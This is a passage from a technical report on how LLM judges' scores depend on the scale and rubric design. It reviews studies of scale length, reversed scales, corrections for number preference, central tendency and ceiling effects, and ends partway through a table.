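With 25 items per benchmark, the figures in most rows of the table are very imprecise. For SummEval, the 0.463 on the 0-to-10 scale has a rough 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.7, and the 0.582 on the 0-to-5 scale has one of 0.25 to 0.8. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* calculates that a similar measurement needs 159 images with two ratings each to estimate an ICC of 0.6 to within 0.1.

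These intervals overstate the uncertainty about the difference, because the same raters scored the same texts on both scales and some of the errors cancel out. But even if the errors in the two estimates correlated at 0.9, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The same is true of the 0-to-10 scale's lead on MT-Bench.

The result for all 150 items is firmer. By the same rough calculation, the gap between 0.853 and 0.805 is larger than chance would usually produce if the errors correlate above about 0.55. A correlation that high is plausible for ratings of the same texts. The gap between 0.853 and 0.840 is too small to justify preferring 0 to 5 over 0 to 100.

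Even if the drop on the 0-to-10 scale is real, the students may have caused much of it. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the other two (0.950, compared with 0.944 and 0.947), while the students agreed with each other slightly worse. The drop was also much larger for the men. From the 0-to-5 scale to the 0-to-10 scale, the six male students' agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and the reliability of their own average fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The six women's agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805, and their reliability hardly changed. In a group of six, one or two people who used the 0-to-10 scale oddly could have this effect.

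This also makes the consistency of the result less convincing. The 0-to-10 scale came last for five of the six models and on five of the six benchmarks, but all these comparisons use the same twelve students' ratings, so an oddity in those ratings would lower all the figures.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures and considered the order of the scales fairly stable. By my count of their figures, though, the 0-to-10 scale came last in only five of the eight runs. Gemini's agreement on the 0-to-100 scale was 0.704 at temperature 0.7 and 0.784 at temperature 1, a bigger gap than between the best and worst scales in the pooled results.

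### Why GPT-4 did best from 1 to 10

Rounding is probably the main reason for the opposite rankings. GPT-4's disadvantage on the 1-to-5 scale mostly disappeared once it could use decimals, and the newer study allowed fractions on every scale. Half points on a 0-to-5 scale give a judge 11 possible scores, as many as whole numbers from 0 to 10.

The two studies also used different statistics. A change in leniency affects the absolute-agreement ICC but not Kendall's tau, the measure used for GPT-4. Suppose the students' and models' average scores both have a standard deviation of 1 point out of 10 and correlate at 0.7. If the models score 0.6 points higher than the students on average, the ICC is about 0.59. If they score a full point higher, it falls to 0.47, although the order of the texts is the same. A change in leniency of less than half a point could therefore produce the whole SummEval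 gap between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales. The researchers note that the models' scores on SummEval correlated relatively well with the students' but had a much lower ICC, which fits this explanation.

The studies also differed in their human scores. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores on every scale with the same expert ratings out of 5, so only GPT-4's behaviour could change between scales. In the newer study, the students' behaviour could change as well.

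The scale affects some models' scores more than others'. The researchers had each model score the full benchmarks on all three scales, converted the scores to a common range and measured how closely each model's scores agreed across the scales. On SummEval, the ICC was 0.895 for Gemini and 0.875 for Llama, but 0.597 for Mistral. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement would have appeared even if they had scored the texts twice on the same scale.

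### How many levels raters can use

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four levels did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and how well they told things apart. These measures improved with more levels, up to about seven. Ratings became somewhat less repeatable with more than ten levels, though people liked the ten-point scale best.

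The gains level off because finer scales reduce only rounding error, not the rater's other errors. Rounding to the nearest level adds an error with a variance of about one-twelfth of the squared distance between levels. If the scale spans 10 points, the texts' quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the rater makes no other errors, reliability is about 0.88 with five evenly spaced levels, 0.97 with ten and almost 1 with a hundred. If the rater also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the figures fall to 0.59, 0.63 and 0.64.

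Language-model judges show a similar pattern in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Seven models scored chatbot dialogues for naturalness, coherence and engagingness on the dataset's original three-point scale, and then on five- and seven-point scales. Averaged over the models and qualities, marginal reliability (the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates) was 0.80 with three levels and 0.93 with both five and seven. This measure doesn't use human ratings, so it can't show whether the extra levels brought the judges' scores closer to people's.

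The same study included a judge that scored images from 0 to 10, but it didn't test a ten-point scale on the dialogues. The image judge had a marginal reliability of at least 0.80 in every test, yet small changes to its prompt, such as typos or synonyms, usually affected it more than they affected the text judges. Images may be harder to judge consistently, so this is weak evidence against the scale.

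Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PersistBench* to test whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing up an old hobby in answer to an unrelated medical question. To choose a rubric for scoring these failures, they had three models score 30 samples with each rubric size from 5 to 10 points.

| Points on the rubric | All three judges gave the same score | All three chose the same broad band | Normalised variance between judges |
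|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 55.2% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 46.7% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 43.3% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 63.3% | 0.088 |

Pulipaka and colleagues chose the five-point rubric, which did best on all these measures. The first column exaggerates its advantage, because judges with more scores to choose from will give exactly the same one less often, even if their opinions are just as close. The other two columns are fairer, and in both the ten-point rubric comes third, behind five and seven points. In the second column, it trails the five-point rubric by two samples out of 30. The test also measured only whether the judges agreed with each other. The researchers later compared a judge with people, but only on the five-point rubric they had already chosen. That judge agreed with the median human score about as well as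 people agreed with one another.

### A scale with zero in the middle

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested a wider range of scales, though on single sentences. They had the ten reasoning models from their accuracy test rate 501 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and 521 for toxicity. People had already rated each sentence from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. The models used that scale and three others: −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimal places, and 0 to 100. The researchers then converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 range.

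Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. The −3-to-3 scale caused most of this. Without it, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average shift was 0.07. A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but a model may well treat 0 as "neutral" and give 0, which converts to 4 on the 1-to-7 scale. Sentiment has a neutral midpoint, and for sentiment the −3-to-3 scale caused no more bias than the 1-to-7 scale. A number's usual meaning can evidently override the meaning the prompt gives it, at least when the prompt is short.

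The finer scales also had smaller errors. For sentiment, the average error per sentence was 0.41 points on the 1-to-7 scale and 0.33 on the 0-to-100 scale. Rounding could explain nearly all of this difference. The human scores are averages and can fall between whole numbers, so a judge limited to whole numbers will often miss them slightly. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, rounding alone would raise an average error of 0.33 to about 0.40.

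The study paired each of the four scales with each of three prompts, which gave different amounts of guidance. In the table, bias is the size of a judge's average signed error, and all figures are in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

| Prompt | What it contained | Toxicity bias | Toxicity bias without −3 to 3 | Toxicity error per sentence | Sentiment error per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A brief instruction and the scale | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
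| Short | Fuller instructions and three examples | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Long | Guidance for each labelled score, scoring principles, reasoning steps and more examples | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The longer prompts helped with toxicity, where people also disagreed more, and made little difference to sentiment. Much of the reduction in bias came from correcting the misunderstanding about zero, but the long prompt also brought the scores for individual sentences closer to the human ratings.

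None of the prompts printed in the paper asks for a written reason along with the score. The closest is the long prompt for the accuracy test, which tells the judge to reason carefully, lists the steps to follow and gives examples with a line of reasoning, but then asks for the verdict alone. All ten models can reason before they answer. In the accuracy test, the researchers also varied how much the models reasoned, and accuracy barely changed, at 96.5% on the default setting and 96.4% on the low one. The study therefore offers some evidence about reasoning before answering, but none about the effect of asking for a one-sentence rationale.

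The choice of scale can also change which judge ranks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. Averaging over models was more useful than averaging over scales. With the same prompt and scale, averaging the scores of three models reduced bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Averaging one model's toxicity scores from three scales reduced bias by 25%, but by only 5% without the −3-to-3 scale.

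## Reversing the scale to test whether judges follow the words or the numbers

Judges using Vaugrante and Hagendorff's −3-to-3 scale seem to have given 0 to harmless sentences because 0 usually means "neutral". In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem on ordinary scales. They kept the descriptions of good and bad work but reversed the numbers, so that on a ten-point scale 1 meant excellent and 10 meant very poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict either way.

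### How the test works

To compare the two versions, the researchers convert each reversed score back to the ordinary scale:

converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a 1-to-10 scale, this is 11 minus the reversed score, so a 3 becomes an 8. They then calculate

Δ = A_floor − A_flip

where A_flip is the share of texts whose ordinary score equals their converted score, and A_floor is the share that get the same score in two ordinary runs. The subtraction is necessary because judges sometimes change their scores even when the prompt is identical and the temperature is 0.

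Here is an invented example with five answers:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary run | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Second ordinary run | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Reversed run | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Reversed run, converted | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The two ordinary runs agree on four answers out of five, so A_floor is 0.8. The first ordinary run and the converted scores agree on three, so A_flip is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2.

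Counting exact matches doesn't measure how far the scores moved. If answer B's converted score had been 2 instead of 7, Δ would still be 0.2. The test also can't detect central tendency, because the conversion doesn't change the middle of the scale, so a judge that gave every text a 3 out of 5 would get a perfect result.

### Results for seven judges

Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Two of these, SummEval and BiGGen-Bench, have human ratings. BiGGen-Bench contains 2,780 chatbot responses, each with its own rubric. The other three benchmarks contain pairs of answers with a known winner, although the judges scored each answer separately. MT-Bench kept its ten-point scale, and the rest used five points. The judges wrote their reasoning before the score and scored one quality per call, so the test doesn't cover giving several scores in one answer.

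The table gives Δ for each combination.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
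| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 values, 34 are positive and one is zero. Thirty exceed 0.02, the level Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter, and 25 of those have a 95% interval entirely above zero. The evidence is weaker for the three proprietary judges. Their results on JudgeBench and RewardBench are consistent with samples of about 60 responses, so a Δ of 0.017 there probably reflects a single response.

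On MT-Bench, Gemma repeated its own score for 96% of the answers but matched it for only 62% after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 74% and 59%. The average Δ on MT-Bench was 0.17, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 on the other benchmarks. Exact matches are rarer on longer scales anyway, so the larger Δ doesn't show that ten-point scales are two or three times worse.

Δ is also an imperfect measure for comparing judges, because the same change in scoring produces a larger Δ in a more consistent judge. Suppose one judge always gives a text a 7, and another gives it 7 or 8 with equal probability. If reversing the scale raises both judges' converted scores by one point, the first judge's agreement falls from 1 to 0, while the second's falls only from 0.5 to 0.25. Gemma's high Δ values may therefore partly reflect its consistency.

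The problem was worst for qualities that require an overall impression. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest Δ for coherence or relevance and their smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the article. On BiGGen-Bench, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know or want) was among the three most affected abilities for six judges, while grounding (keeping to the supplied material) was the least affected on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the numbers when they have something to check against. But safety was the second most affected ability despite its fairly explicit criteria, so this is at best part of the explanation. If they are right, coherence and depth would be among the more vulnerable scores for a long report.

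Most of these changes had little effect on which system came out ahead. On MT-Bench, reversing the scale changed the rankings from five of the seven judges, including Gemma, no more than repeating the run did. But the two scales gave exactly opposite rankings in two cases, GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench and gpt-oss-120B on RewardBench. GPT-4o-mini's two rankings of the four systems on BiGGen-Bench also agreed only weakly, with a tau of 0.29.

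### What the repeated run rules out

The repeated run shows that ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain most of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the judge favors certain numbers. The judge may instead make more mistakes on the reversed scale, which is unfamiliar because high scores usually mean good work.

Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by also running the reversed prompt twice, for GPT-4o-mini on 30 SummEval articles. Its scores matched 90.2% of the time between ordinary runs, 86.6% between reversed runs and 65.0% between the two scales. The judge was therefore slightly less consistent on the reversed scale, but averaging the two baselines only lowers Δ from 0.252 to 0.234. However, a judge that misreads the reversed scale the same way each time would also be consistent, so this check can't rule out unfamiliarity.

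The judges at least followed the reversed scale most of the time. On SummEval, the system rankings from the original and reversed scales had a tau between 0.82 and 0.96, whereas a judge that ignored the reversal would have inverted the ranking.

The prompts may have caused some of the disagreement. The ordinary MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to give a 10 only when it is hard to find any flaw, and 9 or below for even a minor one. The paper doesn't print the reversed prompts, but states that they differ from the ordinary ones only in the score scale. If the reversed prompt kept this instruction's original numbers, the instruction contradicted the scale.

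Personality researchers use reversed questions for a similar purpose. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' answers to ordinary and reversed questions and attributed their apparent personalities largely to response bias. Models often misread negations, but on the one personality test where the researchers left out reversed questions containing them, the results hardly changed, so misreading is unlikely to explain the finding there. Describing oneself is a different task from grading, however, so the finding may not apply to judges.

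Kim and colleagues also tried averaging each ordinary score with its converted reversed score. This mixed average agreed better with human ratings than a single ordinary run did in 13 of 14 cases. But it takes twice as many runs, and averaging two ordinary runs also helps. For the four open-weight judges, the mixed average was clearly better than the average of two ordinary runs in only four of 20 cases and clearly worse in two, so mixing directions is hard to recommend as a general remedy.

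### Correcting for a judge's favourite numbers

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, from August 2026, tries to measure judges' preferences for particular numbers directly. The researchers had ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the scoring range and kept the ten with the lowest perplexity. They gave these to each judge and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each number to get P_random(y). The method worked better overall when the grading instructions came before the request.

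A judge with no preferences would give each number the same probability, U(y), which is 0.2 on a five-point scale. The correction for each number is

B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

When the judge grades a text, the software adds this to the logits before computing the probabilities:

P(y) = softmax(ℓ(y) + λB(y))

The final score is the mean of the corrected distribution. The researchers used texts that people had already scored to choose λ, the strength of the correction, from values between 0.1 and 1. If a judge picks 4 as its random number 40% of the time, a λ of 1 halves the weight of a 4 relative to an uncorrected score, and a λ of 0.5 cuts it by 29%.

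The table gives average Spearman correlations with human scores for five small open models. An older method, contextual calibration, measures the judge's preferences by having it grade an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers, with grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
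| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.138 |

For coherence, the mean squared error also fell from 2.15 to 1.02. Llama accounts for much of the improvement. Its correlation for sentence similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.47, which is about four-fifths of the average gain on that task, and its smaller errors account for two-thirds of the fall in squared error on coherence. Mistral already did well on coherence, and its correlation there did not improve.

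The failure on helpfulness shows the main weakness of the method. On that 0-to-4 scale, all the judges except Prometheus gave most answers a 3. But they didn't particularly favour 3 when picking a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely.

Other evidence suggests that models favour different numbers when picking at random than when scoring. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probabilities that open models assign when asked for a random number. When the range was 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of 33 set-ups with instruction-tuned models. These models also avoided round numbers, which judges overuse when they score. They almost never gave 1 or 10, each of which was typically less than a ten-thousandth as likely as the average number in between. A correction based on those probabilities would multiply the weight of a 10 by more than 8,000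 at full strength and more than double it at the weakest setting. However, the August researchers found that some models favour the ends of the range, so the results of the random-number test may depend heavily on the prompt.

Both kinds of preference get stronger when developers train a model to follow instructions. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after this training. The trained models' scores for translations bunched much more around 8 on a 0-to-9 scale, but usually agreed better with human ratings. Removing the bunching therefore isn't enough to make a judge more accurate.

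A different correction uses a smaller model from the same family, which tends to have similar preferences. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models score the coherence of SummEval summaries on five levels, numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Qwen2.5-14B's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.468 with 1–5 and 0.313 with 2–6. Subtracting a weighted version of the smaller model's log-probabilities from the larger model's raised the average correlation across the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438. The correlation with 1–5 rose only to 0.470, so a developer who already uses that range would gain almost nothing.

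### Rubric order, score labels and sample answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed other parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Five judges wrote feedback and then gave a score from 1 to 5. On BiGGen-Bench, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the digits with letter grades changed 18% and 31% of their scores, respectively, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 17% and 33%. Most changes were one point.

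Li and colleagues didn't repeat the original prompt, so these figures include ordinary variation between runs. In Kim and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, identical prompts produced different scores for 3% to 19% of responses, depending on the judge. Such variation could explain much of the apparent effect of Roman numerals on GPT-4o.

The judges mostly kept their score preferences through all these changes, and only Qwen3-8B's distribution changed much with the order or the labels. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half the responses a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured a 4. GPT-4o's preference persisted with letter grades, so it seems to be at least partly for the second-best level and not only for the digit "4".

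Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as descending order or letter grades, but advise against random order. Their results only weakly support this advice. The changes in correlation with human scores were mostly small and differed between judges, and GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench correlated best with human scores when the levels were in random order (0.595, compared with 0.567 for the usual order).

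Reference answers had a much larger effect. When the prompt included one scored from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the response the same score. A reference answer scored 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores, but it also produced the best or nearly the best agreement with people, probably partly because a good answer gives the judge something useful to compare with. For a developer grading reports, including a single sample report marked 7 could be riskier than including none.

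In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of order by rotating the five levels until each had appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while gpt-oss-20B was biased toward the first position and gpt-oss-120B showed almost no bias. Prompts that told the judge to ignore the order, or to check the text step by step, made little difference. Showing the judge worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

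The order in which qualities are listed also affects their scores. When judges scored four or six qualities in one answer, without giving reasons, moving a quality to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Using the same order for every text ensures that no system gains an advantage from having its texts scored in a different order, but the scores still depend on the order chosen.

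Xu and colleagues also compared scores from one fixed order of levels with scores averaged over several orders. Averaging changed which of four responses scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts, though some of these changes may only have broken ties between whole-number scores. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of that improvement, while running the same order ten times gave 8%.

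## How judges use the middle and the ends of the scale

Kim and colleagues' reversal test can't detect central tendency. Doing so requires human scores for the same texts. Where researchers have collected human scores, the judges often spread their own scores too little, but not all judges bunch them in the middle. Some avoid both ends of the scale, some avoid only the top, and others give almost everything the top score.

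### Slopes for 258 learner essays

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The median essay has 392 words. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. The label for each trait is the average of the two ratings, with halves rounded up. Three fairly cheap language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then scored the essays using the same level descriptions. They scored one trait per call and gave an explanation with each score. Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities and writes no text, scored the essays in two ways.

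Across all six traits, the slope of the judge's score on the label ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini. When the label rises by one level, Gemini's score rises by less than half a level on average. The slope of one human rater's scores on the other's was 0.50, so Gemini looks almost as good as a person by this measure.

That comparison favours the judges, because random error in the score on the horizontal axis lowers a slope, and a single rating contains more error than the average of two. Let V be the variance of the real differences between essays and E the variance of one rater's errors. The slope of one rater on the other is

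V / (V + E)

and a value of 0.50 means that E equals V. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so a third rater of the same quality would have a slope of V / (V + E/2), or 0.67, on the average. Rounding the average adds some error back. A fair comparison value is therefore somewhere between 0.50 and 0.67.

Error in the labels lowers the judges' slopes too, so the judges compress their scores less than slopes of 0.29 and 0.44 suggest. Dividing by 0.67 gives slopes of roughly 0.43 and 0.66, where a human rater would get 1. Allowing for rounding would raise both figures a little.

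The slopes differ considerably by trait:

| Trait | Gemini | Luna | DeepSeek | One rater on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Vocabulary | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Phraseology | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Grammar | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Conventions | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

A slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. A low slope can therefore mean that the judge's scores are bunched, that the judge ranks the essays differently from people, or both. The score levels each judge used help show which is the case.

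| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 4 or 5 | Average difference from the raters' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 0.4% | 25.4% | |
| Gemini | 1.9% | 2.1% | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 18.8% | 4.2% | −0.93 |
| Luna | 24.3% | 0.1% | −1.04 |

The three judges almost never used the top two levels, but Luna and DeepSeek used the bottom level far more than people did. For grammar, Luna gave a 1 to 192 of the 258 essays, while the two human raters gave a 1 only once in 516 ratings. This pattern combines severity with compression, and only Gemini's scores look much like central tendency.

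The judges' severity is easy to correct. Adding one level to every score raises Gemini's exact agreement with the labels from 29.8% to 59.6%, and Luna's from 14.1% to 46.8%. But adding a constant leaves the slope almost unchanged, so the better essays still get too little credit. Before this correction, Gemini's scores were 0.59 levels too low for the essays with the lowest overall scores and 1.09 too low for those with the highest.

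The researchers suggest that the raters had information the judges lacked. The descriptions for cohesion mention identifiable features, such as transitional words. The levels for grammar differ only in whether the errors are "many", "some" or "minimal", and the raters' training presumably taught them how many errors are normal for English learners. The judges' accuracy fits this explanation, since they matched the label for 36% to 45% of essays on cohesion but only 2% to 19% on grammar.

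This explains the severity better than it explains the compression. Gemini and Luna had their lowest slopes on cohesion, their most accurate trait, so their cohesion scores were roughly at the right level but rose very little with quality. Another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, got the same descriptions and scored only 0.23 levels below the raters' mean on average, so the wording alone doesn't make a judge severe. But the Decider still gave a 4 or 5 only 10.7% of the time.

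### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

The three language models also scored the essays with the whole rubric in one call, which is closer to the format this report covers. On ELLIPSE, exact agreement rose by 5.9 percentage points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, and fell by 1.5 for DeepSeek, a drop that could easily be chance. The two gains are the opposite of what Stureborg and colleagues' advice to score one quality at a time would suggest.

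Luna's improvement was uneven. Its agreement with the labels rose from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary and from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion, the trait it had scored least severely. A halo effect could explain this if scoring the traits together pulled their scores towards a common level. Checking this would require the correlations between traits in both formats, which the study doesn't report.

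The gain didn't extend to the study's other eight sets of texts. Pooled over these, agreement changed by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and all three intervals include zero. Luna did 5.3 points worse on one set of answers to general questions.

The format still changed many individual scores. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of text-criterion pairs, compared with 13.8% when it repeated the same whole-rubric prompt on a smaller sample. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update may have contributed. Scoring one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. This may still be worthwhile for a developer who needs the dimensions to be independent, but these results give no reason to expect more accurate scores.

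### Avoiding both ends: clock drawings

The clearest test of central tendency comes from medicine and uses images, not long text. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score drawings from a common test for cognitive impairment, in which people draw a clock showing 11:10. The models scored each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), without giving a reason. The test set contained 597 drawings, with about 100 at each level, so any shortage of extreme scores can't be due to a shortage of very poor or very accurate drawings.

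GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100. A common summary statistic, the share of scores within one point of the human score, does not show this pattern. GPT-5's share was 92%, about the same as that of the best image classifier trained specifically for this task (91%).

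Errors at the end of a scale can only go inwards, so any imperfect rater will seem to avoid the ends. As a baseline for this effect, the trained classifier made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5's slope was also lower by 0.049 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096), so the difference between GPT-5 and an ordinary imperfect rater is real but fairly small.

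Zhang and colleagues also note that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 that they had scored 5. They take this to mean that GPT-5 could use the top score but was reluctant to. It could equally mean that GPT-5 couldn't tell a 4 from a 5. The bottom of the scale is better evidence of reluctance. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that people had scored 0 and to only two that they had scored 1, so it distinguished between them to some extent but rarely gave a 0.

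The researchers then tried two other versions of the prompt. One added 30 example drawings, five for each score. The other removed the clinical terms, in case they made the model cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, no examples | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical, 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| No clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

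Examples more than doubled the number of correct 5s but helped little at the bottom of the scale. Removing the clinical terms made scoring at the top much worse, which is evidence against the idea that medical language causes the problem. But the new prompt also dropped a reference to the published scoring criteria, so GPT-5 may have lost useful information.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compression is intrinsic to the models and not an artefact of the prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because they tried only two changes to the prompt and one of them fixed a good part of the problem. They did find a similar pattern in a second set of 386 drawings from Thailand. Some models were also too severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5.

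### Crowding at 10: mathematics solutions

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems with whole numbers from 1 to 10. The judges wrote a summary and a detailed analysis before giving each solution one score, so the rationale was much longer than a sentence. Each of the 70 problems had ten solutions, one by the mathematician who wrote the problem and nine by language models. Four of the models' solutions were correct and five were wrong.

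OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale. Two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, concentrated their scores near 10. A perfect judge would also have given many 10s, because half of the solutions were correct, but each Qwen judge scored 53% of the wrong solutions above its own average for the problem. GPT-5.2's average of 9.64 for the faithfulness of summaries suggests that newer models can also concentrate their scores near 10 on other tasks.

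A ceiling makes ranking harder because it creates ties: a judge that gives a flawed solution a 10 has no higher score for a better one. Suppose a judge gives a 10 to all five correct solutions and to three of the five wrong ones. A developer who picks one of the 10s at random gets a correct solution only five times in eight. Another measure is the AUC, the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong solution in which the correct one scores higher, with ties counting as half. Ten of the 25 pairs are in the right order and 15 are tied, so the AUC is 17.5/25, or 0.70. If the judge had scored the three wrong solutions one point lower, the ranking would have been perfect.

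Repeating the judgement and averaging the scores can break some of these ties. Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores per solution, with these results:

| Judge | Use of the scale | Top-ranked solution is correct | AUC | Expert's solution scores above the average wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Broad | 72% | 0.69 | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Broad | 67% | 0.71 | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B | Near 10 | 61% | 0.66 | 47% |
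| Qwen3-235B | Mostly near 10 | 63% | 0.69 | 67% |

The GPT-OSS judges were better at finding one correct solution, the task that a ceiling effect should harm most. Over all pairs, though, the larger Qwen judge did about as well, despite having the strongest ceiling effect. Few developers will pay for 64 calls per text. The average of eight calls was typically within half a point of the 64-call average, but half a point could still reorder solutions that all score near 10.

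The last column shows that widely spread scores aren't necessarily valid. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one for only about half of the problems. The experts often wrote brief sketches or relied on published results, and under the prompt's instructions, high-level arguments were insufficient unless explicitly justified. The judge may have marked down correct mathematics because it followed those instructions.

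The GPT-OSS judges' rankings hardly depended on the prompt. The researchers tried a proof-grading prompt with a 0-to-7 scale and another that called only for a yes-or-no judgment of whether the solution was correct. The Spearman correlations between the rankings from the three prompts were 0.91 to 0.96. This agreement is less surprising because the rankings used averages of 64 calls rather than single scores. An average of 64 yes-or-no answers can take 65 different values, so even the yes-or-no prompt could produce a fine-grained ranking.

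The researchers didn't run this test on the Qwen judges, whose ceiling might have made their rankings less stable. The high correlations also don't show that the rankings were right, because a judge can make the same mistakes with every prompt.

### Whether a fuller rubric helps

One possible remedy for bunched scores is to describe each level in more detail. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much such detail helps by removing it. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded model-written answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They graded first with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, and finally with neither.

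| What the judges had | ICC between judges | Spread between answers, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | 100% |
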